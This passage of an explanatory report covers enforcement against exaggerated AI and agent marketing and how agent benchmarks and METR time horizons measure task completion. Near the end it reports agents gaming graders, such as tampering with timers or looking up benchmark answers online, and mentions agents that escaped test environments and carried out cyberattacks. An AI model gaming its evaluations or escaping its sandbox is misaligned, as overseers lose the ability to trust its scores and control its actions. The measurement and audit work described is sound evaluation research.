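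AI-related suits made up 13% of the main category of filings in that half-year, but 73% of the associated fall in companies' market value. Cornerstone Research measures this fall as the change in a company's value around the end of the period covered by the suit. The measure is not an estimate of the harm done by fraud, and a few very large companies can dominate it. On a second measure, which starts from the company's peak value, two suits accounted for about two-thirds of the total.

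A filed complaint is also weaker evidence than an SEC order. Shareholders generally cannot demand a company's internal documents until a judge has refused to dismiss the case, so their complaints often have to rely on press reports, public filings and accounts from former employees.

### Whether agents make false claims easier to catch

In *Agent Washing* (March 2026), the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton expects claims about agents to bring more legal trouble than older claims about AI, for two main reasons. First, companies are under pressure to say that their agents produce measurable results, which tempts them to describe a pilot as a finished system. Second, the resulting claims are specific, which makes them easier to disprove than a claim that an AI "assists with analysis". If a company says that its agent "reviews contracts" or "executes trades", a regulator, customer or whistleblower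 can compare the claim with the agent's failure rate and the amount of human involvement.

The Nate and Presto cases support this argument. In both, the SEC could compare a statement about human involvement with evidence of who had entered the orders. But a claim that is testable in principle can still be impossible to check without the company's records, as Nate's investors found. Debevoise itself notes that the word "agent" remains vague.

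If specific claims carry more legal risk, companies may also switch to vague ones such as "our AI assists your team", which are much easier to defend. It would be better for buyers if companies followed Debevoise's advice to test and document their claims, and to define "agent" internally before using the word in public.

The memo's other main argument is that saying too little about an agent's risks can create liability. A company might truthfully report that agents handle much of its customer service, but omit that they often fail, that staff must approve their replies or that nobody can reconstruct their decisions afterwards. Investors would then think the system more mature than it is. The argument fits the rule against misleading omissions, which applies most clearly when the missing fact would change the meaning of something the company has already said. A company that promotes its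 agents therefore has more of a duty to describe their faults than one that never mentions them. The argument is still a prediction, since the memo cites no case that a regulator has brought on this basis.

### How much the cases can establish

There are very few of these cases. Quinn Emanuel's survey of the SEC's AI cases discusses four in any detail and leaves out Presto. Even if only about 130 vendors sold real agents in mid-2025, as Gartner estimated, a handful of cases, mostly about other kinds of product, cannot show how often vendors of agents mislead people. The Federal Trade Commission's cases over claims made to customers add to the number, but regulators do not choose their targets at random, so the larger set cannot show this either.

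Enforcement agencies tend to choose blatant cases, which are easier to win. Saniger allegedly claimed an automation rate over 90% when the actual rate was close to zero. A vendor that reports a 90% success rate because it counts silent customers as satisfied, when a stricter count would give 70%, is much less likely to face an SEC case. The absence of a case is therefore not a sign that a vendor's figures are sound. Enforcement records also contain almost no examples of claims that were too low, because investors rarely sue when a product works better than they had been told.

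Settlements leave the legal limits unclear because no court has had to decide how misleading a claim about AI must be to be illegal. Quinn Emanuel calls the Saniger case the first over AI disclosure to head for trial. A verdict would help clarify those limits, but it might not help much with ordinary marketing, since a jury could convict on the alleged concealment without deciding where acceptable exaggeration ends.

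Finally, enforcement comes late. Presto's misleading statements began in November 2021, and the SEC issued its order in January 2025, after Nasdaq had delisted the company. Saniger sent the email about 93% to 97% more than five years before the charges. The SEC normally has five years to seek civil penalties. By a simple count that includes a two-week extension Saniger had signed, it sued only days before the deadline for Nate's first $4 million investment. The technology had changed a lot by then. Browser agents now attempt the job that Nate advertised, and whether Nate faked it in 2020 doesn't show whether they can do it.

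## Enforcement over claims made to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is the main US enforcer when a company misleads its customers rather than its investors. State attorneys general can also act. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a seller meant to deceive, so its cases depend mostly on what the seller claimed and the evidence it had for those claims.

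### Deception and substantiation

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC (2016) restated its 1983 test for deception. To be deceptive, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning that it would probably affect what they buy or do. If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC judges what is reasonable from that group's perspective. The customer can also be a company. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, notes that many of the FTC's recent AI-washing cases involve claims made to businesses.

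Before making a factual claim, a seller must have evidence for it, known as substantiation. The rule goes back to a 1972 FTC decision about a Pfizer sunburn product. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* explains that a claim made without a reasonable basis breaks the law even if it is true. A vendor that advertises a 90% resolution rate without measuring it therefore breaks the law, even if the rate is later measured at 90%.

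The evidence a seller needs depends on the claim. If an advertisement implies a certain kind of support, such as independent tests, the FTC expects the seller to have it. Otherwise the seller needs a "reasonable basis". The law firm Davis+Gilbert lists six factors that determine how much evidence that requires: the type of claim, the type of product, the benefits of a truthful claim, how easily the seller could gather evidence, the consequences if the claim is false, and how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable.

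A company selling a customer-service agent has a log of every conversation, so the company would find it hard to justify not checking the resolution rate it claims. Evidence about an agent that drafts medical notes takes more work to gather, because clinicians have to read the notes, but a false claim about that agent could also do much more harm.

### DoNotPay

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", a chatbot that would draft demand letters, contracts and court filings. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* alleges that the company never tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer. Employees had not checked the quality of most of its legal documents, and the company had no attorneys to check them.

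If a user chose "Sue Now" after an assault, the chatbot asked only for a short phrase about the incident and then invited further questions or concerns. Whatever the user typed next, it gave the same irrelevant reply about personal details and then produced a half-page letter. Selling such a fixed routine as an agent today would be agent washing. A subscriber could have discovered the routine in a few minutes by entering two different stories and comparing the results.

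The case is weaker evidence about the quality of the letters. The FTC alleged that the claims were "false or misleading or were not substantiated", so it did not have to measure how often the letters were wrong, and its complaint includes no error rate.

DoNotPay also kept using the slogan "the world's first robot lawyer" after promising to stop. Its chief executive told the California Bar in January 2022 that the company would drop the phrase, and the company repeated the promise in June 2023. The FTC found the phrase in app stores that November.

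The final order requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, according to the FTC (2025). It also bars the company from claiming, without good evidence, that a product performs like a lawyer. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* extends this ban to "any other type of professional", which would cover an "AI accountant" or an "AI software engineer".

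### Accuracy figures from Workado and Pieces

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the developers of the underlying model had trained or fine-tuned it to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. The tool correctly classified about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. It was not an agent, but the same problem could arise if a vendor tested an agent on tidy sample tickets and then sold it to a help desk that receives many vague and angry ones.

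An FTC official said that the tool "did no better than a coin toss", which may be too harsh. The FTC's press release gives 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, but the analysis quoted above applies it to AI-generated text only. If the analysis is right, the tool's overall accuracy also depends on how it handled human writing. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and cleared 98% of human text would be right about 75% of the time on an even mix. That is still far below the advertised 98%, so the case against the advertisement holds even if the coin-toss comparison is too harsh.

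Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) dates the FTC's final order against Workado to 28 August 2025. The order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The proposed version also required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making such a claim. Buyers of agents would benefit if every vendor did this.

The State of Texas challenged a much bolder claim by Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI product that summarises patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) quotes the product's advertised "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". A hallucination is a false or misleading output. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. The Texas Attorney General found the company's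 figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stood by its rate.

To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 notes, someone would have to check about 300,000 notes and find no severe errors. At five minutes per note, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one clinician. A company could check the notes with software, but it would then need to know how many errors the software misses.

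The unit of the error rate also matters. If a vendor counts errors per statement and each note contains 50 statements, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means a severe error in 1 of every 2,000 notes. A busy hospital could produce 2,000 notes in days.

The settlement addressed this problem sensibly by requiring Pieces to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). It imposed no fine, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024).

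### Air AI

In August 2025, the FTC sued Air AI, which sold a telephone agent that would supposedly replace sales and customer-service staff. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the company's marketing included three of the four common claims about agents, those about autonomy, reliability and self-improvement. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) suggests that the suit may be the first consumer protection case over the marketing of agents or the replacement of employees.

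| Air AI's marketing | The FTC's allegations |
|---|---|
| Can do "the entire job of a full time agent" | Often could not place calls, book appointments or take down email addresses |
| "Requires zero management" | Customers had to script an answer to every potential question |
| "Never fails to deliver consistent performance" | In one customer's tests, it hung up on people and made up answers |
| "Constantly learning/training" on its own | Nothing specific |

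That customer had bought a license to resell the agent and spent months preparing a version for a building company. The agent only had to answer questions about a few floor plans and schedule follow-up meetings. It read out parts of the script that were not meant for callers and had trouble transcribing basic details, so the customer decided not to show it to the builder. The customer would have saved a lot of money by running what was effectively a buyer's trial before buying the license.

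The complaint shows that the product failed some customers badly, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Words like "often" could mean 30% or 90%, and the FTC did not report a controlled test. Some customers never got access to the agent. Much of the case concerns money rather than technology. The FTC alleged that Air AI took about $19 million from customers through false promises of earnings and refunds, charging up to $100,000 for a license.

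The parties settled in March 2026. The proposed order includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it because the defendants could not pay. They owe $50,000. The order also bans them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any product.

In a similar case, Growth Cave advertised software that would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), the FTC alleged that users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages to customers by hand. Anyone could check that claim by listing the steps and noting whether the software or a person did each one.

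### Cox Media Group

In 2023 Cox Media Group, which owns radio and television stations, began selling small businesses a service called Active Listening. Cox claimed that AI identified relevant conversations picked up by phones, televisions and smart speakers, so that a business could advertise to people nearby who had just mentioned needing its services. The FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* alleges that the service used no voice data and that Cox was reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup.

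Cox's salespeople told skeptical customers that voice-related behavior made up 40–50% of the behavioral data and that 570 sources supplied voice data. Precise figures like these are not evidence that anyone measured anything. Customers could more easily have checked Cox's offer to target people by location, for example within ten miles of Orlando. The lists actually covered the whole country.

The FTC also charged two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, with supplying the sales pitches and marketing materials that Cox used to mislead customers. A company that builds an agent for others to resell could face the same charge if it gives them marketing materials that exaggerate what the agent can do.

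The FTC issued final orders on 26 August 2026. Cox must pay $880,000 and the other two companies $25,000 each. None of them admitted wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) describes duties that may matter more than the payments. The companies must keep any tests or studies that contradict their advertising claims for five years after they last make the claim, and FTC staff may pose as customers without notice. The FTC added that the service would have been illegal even if it had worked as advertised, because nobody had properly consented to the listening.

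### Productivity claims and the National Advertising Division

Companies can also challenge a rival's advertising before the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body run by BBB National Programs. Its decisions do not have the force of law, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can cite them. Fleischaker lists three recurring problems in the NAD's work on AI: companies advertise features before releasing them, publish demonstrations that the product cannot consistently match, and base productivity claims on users' impressions.

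In June 2025, the National Advertising Division (NAD) issued a decision on Microsoft's productivity claims for its Copilot assistant. Microsoft had advertised that between 67% and 75% of users said they were more productive, depending on how many weeks they had used it. NAD concluded that the study showed only that users felt more productive, not that their productivity had objectively risen. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed with some of NAD's conclusions but agreed to follow the recommendations.

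NAD was right to distinguish perceived from actual productivity. If 75% of users feel more productive, the average saving could be two minutes a day or two hours. People still using a tool after ten weeks may also be the ones who liked it most. A company with access to work records could compare how long the same kind of task takes with and without the assistant. The survey is still good evidence that people like the product, and it is fine to advertise that.

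### The FTC's changes of course

The FTC has reversed itself on one AI case. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC* that Ferguson objected to penalizing a developer for the possibility that others would use a general-purpose tool deceptively, and warned that this would chill innovation. In December 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC set the order aside. CFO Dive reports that the agency cited a White House plan that called for removing theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

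The Rytr reversal did not loosen the rules on advertising. The objection to the Rytr case concerned what customers might do with the tool, while the cases against DoNotPay, Air AI and Cox concerned the companies' own statements. Ferguson voted for the DoNotPay case on the same day as his Rytr dissent. In the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he described the DoNotPay case as holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as every other industry. The settlements with Growth Cave, Air AI and Cox all came after the reversal.

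In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Despite its broad title, the statement concerns companies that deliberately steer a model away from a correct answer without telling users, according to Frankfurt Kurnit (2026). It does not target ordinary errors caused by a model's technical limits. A company may pursue goals other than accuracy if it discloses this prominently, and a line in the terms of service is not enough.

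Under the proposal, a vendor that advertises a shopping agent as finding the best deal, but designs it to favor shops that pay a commission, would probably need to tell users about this. However, the proposal sets no standard for claims about capability, such as how a vendor should measure a task-completion rate or how many test runs it needs before advertising one. Those claims remain subject to the general rules on deception and substantiation.

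### The investigation of AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), the agency had opened the investigation that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents, covered in a later section, in which their agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

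BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an FTC official told Reuters the agency planned to formally demand information and compel executives to testify. The plan includes METR, a research group that evaluates AI models but does not sell them. METR may hold evidence that developers have not published, which makes it an obvious source. But developers may show outside evaluators less if they expect the material to reach a regulator.

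Ferguson has also rejected the idea that an agent's independence excuses its maker. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he compared agents to tools. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" This is a good answer to a company that advertises an agent's autonomy and then blames the agent when something goes wrong. The comparison works less well when an agent does something nobody asked for.

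According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate that hacking laws are badly suited to agents because they require a person to act intentionally. The FTC's test for deception doesn't require intent. If a company told customers that its agent could not act outside certain limits, and the agent did so anyway, the FTC could bring a case about the statement without settling who intended the act.

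Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need detailed logs of who authorized each task, which permissions the agent had and what limits applied. This is a commentator's interpretation, not a rule, but a vendor that kept such logs and recorded when staff stepped in would have most of the data it needs to calculate a human intervention rate.

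The investigation could also make safety promises easier to enforce. The day before the FTC's confirmation, leading AI companies agreed at the White House to establish voluntary standards. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC can enforce such public commitments. A company that promises to follow a safety practice and then doesn't may have deceived its customers, even if no law required the practice.

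### Two actions outside the United States

Italy's competition authority has gone further than the FTC on ordinary errors. In June 2025 it opened a case against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case after DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings. The authority did not need to show that DeepSeek had exaggerated the chatbot's accuracy, because the alleged fault was an omission. US law also covers misleading omissions, but the FTC's proposed statement of July 2026 does not target ordinary errors.

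South Korea has tried a quicker method. In 2025 the Korea Fair Trade Commission and the Korea Consumer Agency searched online listings for home appliances and found 20 suspected cases of AI washing, including products whose "AI" was a simple sensor that adjusted a setting. Sellers corrected the listings. A sweep like this can fix a false label within months, whereas the FTC's orders against Cox came about three years after the advertising began. But it only works for claims that officials can check by reading a product description, and they can't check an agent's completion rate that way.

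### Whether the penalties deter

Air AI's $50,000 payment is about 0.26% of what it allegedly took from customers. In Click Profit, a case about online stores supposedly run with an "AI-backed bot", the FTC also partly suspended judgments of $7.3 million and $13.6 million, according to DLA Piper. Techdirt called DoNotPay's $193,000 payment "small potatoes" for a company that had raised over $25 million.

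Leaving aside legal costs and damage to a company's reputation, these sums are too small to deter sellers. Some sellers are never caught, so even a company that had to repay everything if caught would come out ahead on average, and Air AI's owners had to repay far less than that.

In the FTC's defense, ordering a larger payment would have done little for the victims, because the FTC cannot collect money that no longer exists. One of Air AI's owners had told customers in August 2024 that the owners had spent every dollar. The suspension also depends on the defendants' sworn financial disclosures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026). Suing earlier might have helped more, since the alleged deception began by February 2023 and the FTC sued two and a half years later.

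The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but once an administrative order is final, each violation of the order can cost up to $53,088. That gives a company that plans to stay in business good reason to comply, but it is a much weaker deterrent for people who can close one company and start another. For this reason, the bans on Air AI's owners personally are probably worth more than the judgment.

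A vendor may also contest a case instead of settling. In March 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that the FTC had issued against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, through its own internal proceedings. PPC Land points out that the ruling does not obviously affect settlements, because the companies agreed to them. It could still give a vendor more leverage in negotiating one.

These cases also put more pressure on some vendors than on others. DLA Piper counted 12 AI-washing cases between 2024 and August 2025, seven of which involved business opportunities or coaching. Most of these defendants have little in common with a large software company. Fleischaker reports more than a dozen cases in 2025 alone, presumably using a broader definition.

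### The case against strict enforcement

Strict rules on evidence can also keep useful information from buyers. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* gives the example of health claims for breakfast cereals. The claims would have done little harm if wrong and a lot of good if right, and the advertisements pushed rival companies to compete on health. The same may be true of claims for an agent that saves a small business hours of paperwork. If its maker cannot afford a large study and so says nothing, buyers may choose a worse product from a company with more money for testing.

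In a related point about DoNotPay, Ferguson doubted that aggressively protecting lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised one that did less. People who cannot afford a lawyer might gain a lot from an imperfect but honestly advertised product.

The FTC's cases so far do not illustrate this problem well. DoNotPay had not tested its claim, Workado's model suited a different kind of text, and Cox's product did not exist in the form Cox described. These precedents pose little risk to a startup with a working agent and a reasonable test. Pieces is a harder case, because it published a specific error rate and maintained that the rate was correct. Actions like the one against Pieces could add to the pressure on companies to make only vague claims.

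The substantiation rule already allows for some of this, because the evidence it requires depends partly on how much that evidence costs to get and how much harm a false claim would do. A vendor can also make a smaller claim. A company that has checked 3,000 medical notes and found no severe errors can report that result, which supports a severe error rate below about 1 in 1,000, although it cannot advertise a rate below 1 in 100,000.

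## Benchmark tests of task completion

A vendor can raise its resolution rate by changing what it counts. This is harder to do on a benchmark that somebody else wrote, where every agent gets the same tasks and the same scoring. In an agent benchmark, unlike a written exam for chatbots, the agent has to change something, such as a file or a database record, and the score depends mainly on whether it made the right change.

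### A task in a simulated company

In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), Xu and colleagues introduced a benchmark of the same name that imitates a small software firm. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), the firm uses Plane to manage projects, GitLab to store code, RocketChat for messages and ownCloud for files. Language models simulate the agent's colleagues. The 175 tasks cover software engineering, project management, human resources, finance and administration, although *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) criticizes the coverage of finance as cursory.

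In an invented task in the same style, the agent has to prepare an order for laptops. Its instructions are to ask three team leads how many they need, find the price list in ownCloud, and save a spreadsheet with the total cost. The scaffold, an open-source program called OpenHands, passes the instructions to the model and lets it browse, run code and send chat messages. Two team leads reply with a number. The third says her team needs five but two have already arrived, so the agent has to work out that she needs three more. It then looks up the price, calculates the total and uploads the spreadsheet.

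When the agent stops, a grading script goes through a list of checkpoints. In this example, it might check that the agent wrote to all three team leads, that the spreadsheet is in the right folder and that the total is correct. An agent that ordered five laptops for the third team would get partial credit, but it would not have completed the task. Buyers should check whether a vendor is quoting the partial-credit score or the share of tasks completed. If a benchmark averaged the checkpoints, an agent that got four out of five right on every task would score 80% without completing any.

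The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested completed 30% of the tasks. With 175 tasks, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. The simulation is easier to work in than most offices in some ways, since the simulated coworkers are always available.

### First scores and later ones

The 30% figure is now out of date, as are the first results on other well-known agent benchmarks. OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate ordinary desktop programs. In April 2024 the best model completed about 12% of its tasks, compared with 72% for people. In tau-bench, released two months later, an agent serves a simulated customer while following a company's policies, and GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. On CRMArena-Pro, a 2025 test of sales and service work, leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when the request came in a single message, and about 35% when they had to ask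 for missing details. Sierra built tau-bench and Salesforce built CRMArena-Pro, so the low scores on both came from companies that sell agents.

Scores on such tests have risen quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of OSWorld, slightly above the human score. Citing the 2024 results as evidence that agents cannot use a computer therefore understates their ability. A near-perfect score on an old test is not very informative either, because once the leading agents fail only a few tasks, some of those failures may be due to faults in the tasks, and the benchmark can no longer show which agent is better.

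### METR's time horizon

A completion rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks are. The evaluation group METR measures difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured this way, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

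METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For attempts of one hour and four hours, this is two hours.) The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and a program scores each one as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

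$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t))}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $P$ is 50%.

Suppose an agent has a 10-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.6. For $P$ to be 80%, the exponential term must equal 1/4, so $0.6(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$ must equal $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, which means the task must be shorter than the horizon by a factor of $2^{2.31}$, or about 5. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore about two hours.

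The result depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler curve, in which the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, with task length measured by the time a human would need. The table applies both curves to the same 10-hour horizon.

| Required success rate | Task length on METR's curve, with β = 0.6 | Task length with a constant failure rate |
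|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes | 91 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

The bottom row is very speculative. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

On either curve, the 50% figure is a poor guide to what a company can hand over. Failing half the time may be acceptable if mistakes are cheap to spot, for example when code either passes a good set of tests or doesn't. It would be absurd for an agent that pays invoices. The figure also hides how the failures are distributed. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.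 (A later section covers pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of $k$ runs.)

The term "time horizon" is easy to misuse in marketing. A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 10 hours, not to how long the agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Cursor's agents ran for almost a week, but a long run is not evidence of a long horizon. Completing a thousand one-hour jobs is also not the same as completing a thousand-hour task. METR compares the agent with somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, because METR's tasks come with all the necessary instructions. An employee who knows the company's software might finish a "two-hour" task much faster.

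### The latest estimates

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 it was growing faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but soon considered this much too conservative.

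The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks hard enough to show where such a model starts to fail. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it had only 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. By May, METR warned on its website that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, so the work-week figure is probably at least as uncertain as the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6.

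Even the human times that METR measured are noisy. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that about 80% of individual attempt times fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task that METR lists as 12 hours from an estimate could easily take 3 hours or 48. METR concluded that correcting for this noise might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but could not rule out any effect from no change to a 60% reduction.

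Failures on easy tasks can also raise a model's 50% horizon, because they flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, which implies that the original was a little over one hour. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 12-hour figure, but one hour would be a better guide for a buyer who needs the agent to succeed four times in five.

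*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time of METR's time horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and taking the failed ones into account increased the horizons by 28–47%.

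Equal multiples of a time horizon don't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI and compared this with the time it takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

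METR's older tasks all had answers that a program could check. The November update added tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

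### Graders that pass bad work

A grading script can check only what its writers thought of. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch the errors that result. The checklist covers whether an agent needs the relevant ability to pass the tasks and whether the grader can tell success from failure.

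Zhu and colleagues' best example comes from tau-bench. Some of its simulated customers ask for things that company policy forbids, such as a refund on a ticket that doesn't qualify. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, but an agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, and the grader passed it. An agent that only gave empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks. They also found that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, had too few tests to catch some incorrect fixes. Such faults can make agents look better or worse than they are, and the researchers found errors of up to 100% in relative terms.

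Code that passes a benchmark's tests can still be unusable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. Maintainers reject plenty of human-written code too, so the agents' shortcomings don't explain the full 50%. But METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when it is scored by automatic tests.

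### Tasks the model has already seen

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If a benchmark's tasks and answers are online, a model may have learned them in training, a problem known as contamination. The model can then score well without being able to do similar tasks it has not seen.

One way to look for contamination is to compare public tasks with private ones. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. METR found that leaving these out changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10% for most models, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

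METR concluded that the high scores seemed legitimate, although the difference looks suspicious. Nearly all of the difference came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, in which the agent has to make something work better or faster. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one such task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was also very good at similar problems elsewhere. The comparison is perhaps more useful as a warning about small samples, because removing 34 of the 228 tasks lowered the estimate by 40%.

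### Agents that game the grader

An agent can also get a high score by exploiting the test. If a program measures how fast some code runs, for example, the agent might tamper with the timer instead of improving the code. METR uses keywords and language models to search its runs for this behavior, and several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. Outsiders can't do the same for a benchmark that publishes only the final percentage. A later section compares how often different models cheat.

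The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, by Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), publishes the full log of every run, so readers can check how an agent reached its answer. In these logs, some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task. A grader that checked only the answer could easily have missed this.

### Scaffolds and budgets

Kapoor and Stroebl ran nine models on nine benchmarks through the same testing software, mainly to make scores comparable. The 21,730 runs covered programming, web browsing, science and customer service, and cost about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. Many companies that buy agents could afford that total, and vendors could afford it more easily.

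Their design separates the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Without this, a vendor can credit its new model with a gain that came from better tools or instructions. In most runs, setting a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy. If a vendor tries several settings and publishes the best score, that score will tend to reflect luck as well as skill.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the vendor counts the task as done when any of five independent attempts succeeds, the score rises to about 97%. That score is fair for a product that makes five attempts and can identify a correct one, but badly misleading for a product that makes only one attempt.

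A weak scaffold can also make a model look worse than it is. Before its main tests, METR tries each model on a small, separate set of tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. A vendor whose agent does badly in an outside test can reasonably ask whether the tester did the same.

### When a vendor's figure and an outside one differ

In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI, which created the test, tried the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI's original results had included a lower score close to Epoch's, but the higher one got most of the attention. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing time, or tested the model on an earlier set of problems. The released model also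 differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Any of these differences could also cause two scores for the same agent to differ, although FrontierMath itself does not test office work.

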